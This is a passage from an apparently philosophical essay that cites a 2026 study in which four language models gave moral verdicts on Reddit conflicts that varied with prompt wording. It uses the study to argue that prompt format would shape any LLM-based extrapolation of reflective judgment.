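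Programmers who can't simulate a brain might ask a language model what someone would conclude after reflection. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault in 2,939 everyday conflicts posted on Reddit. For a sample of 1,200 original and reworded versions, they changed only how they asked, for example by requiring the explanation before the verdict or moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed 67.6 per cent of the time, and only 35.7 per cent stayed the same across all three formats tested, one of which gave no instructions. Some of this variation is noise, because the models changed their verdicts in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when asked the same question again, and the researchers had to sort the free-form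 answers into categories. Models that reason at length before answering were also unstable. Newer models than these may be more consistent. But if a model like these ran the extrapolation, the format of the question would be an idealization condition. Two programmers who agreed about how much Fred should learn and in what order could get opposite verdicts because one of them asked for the explanation first.
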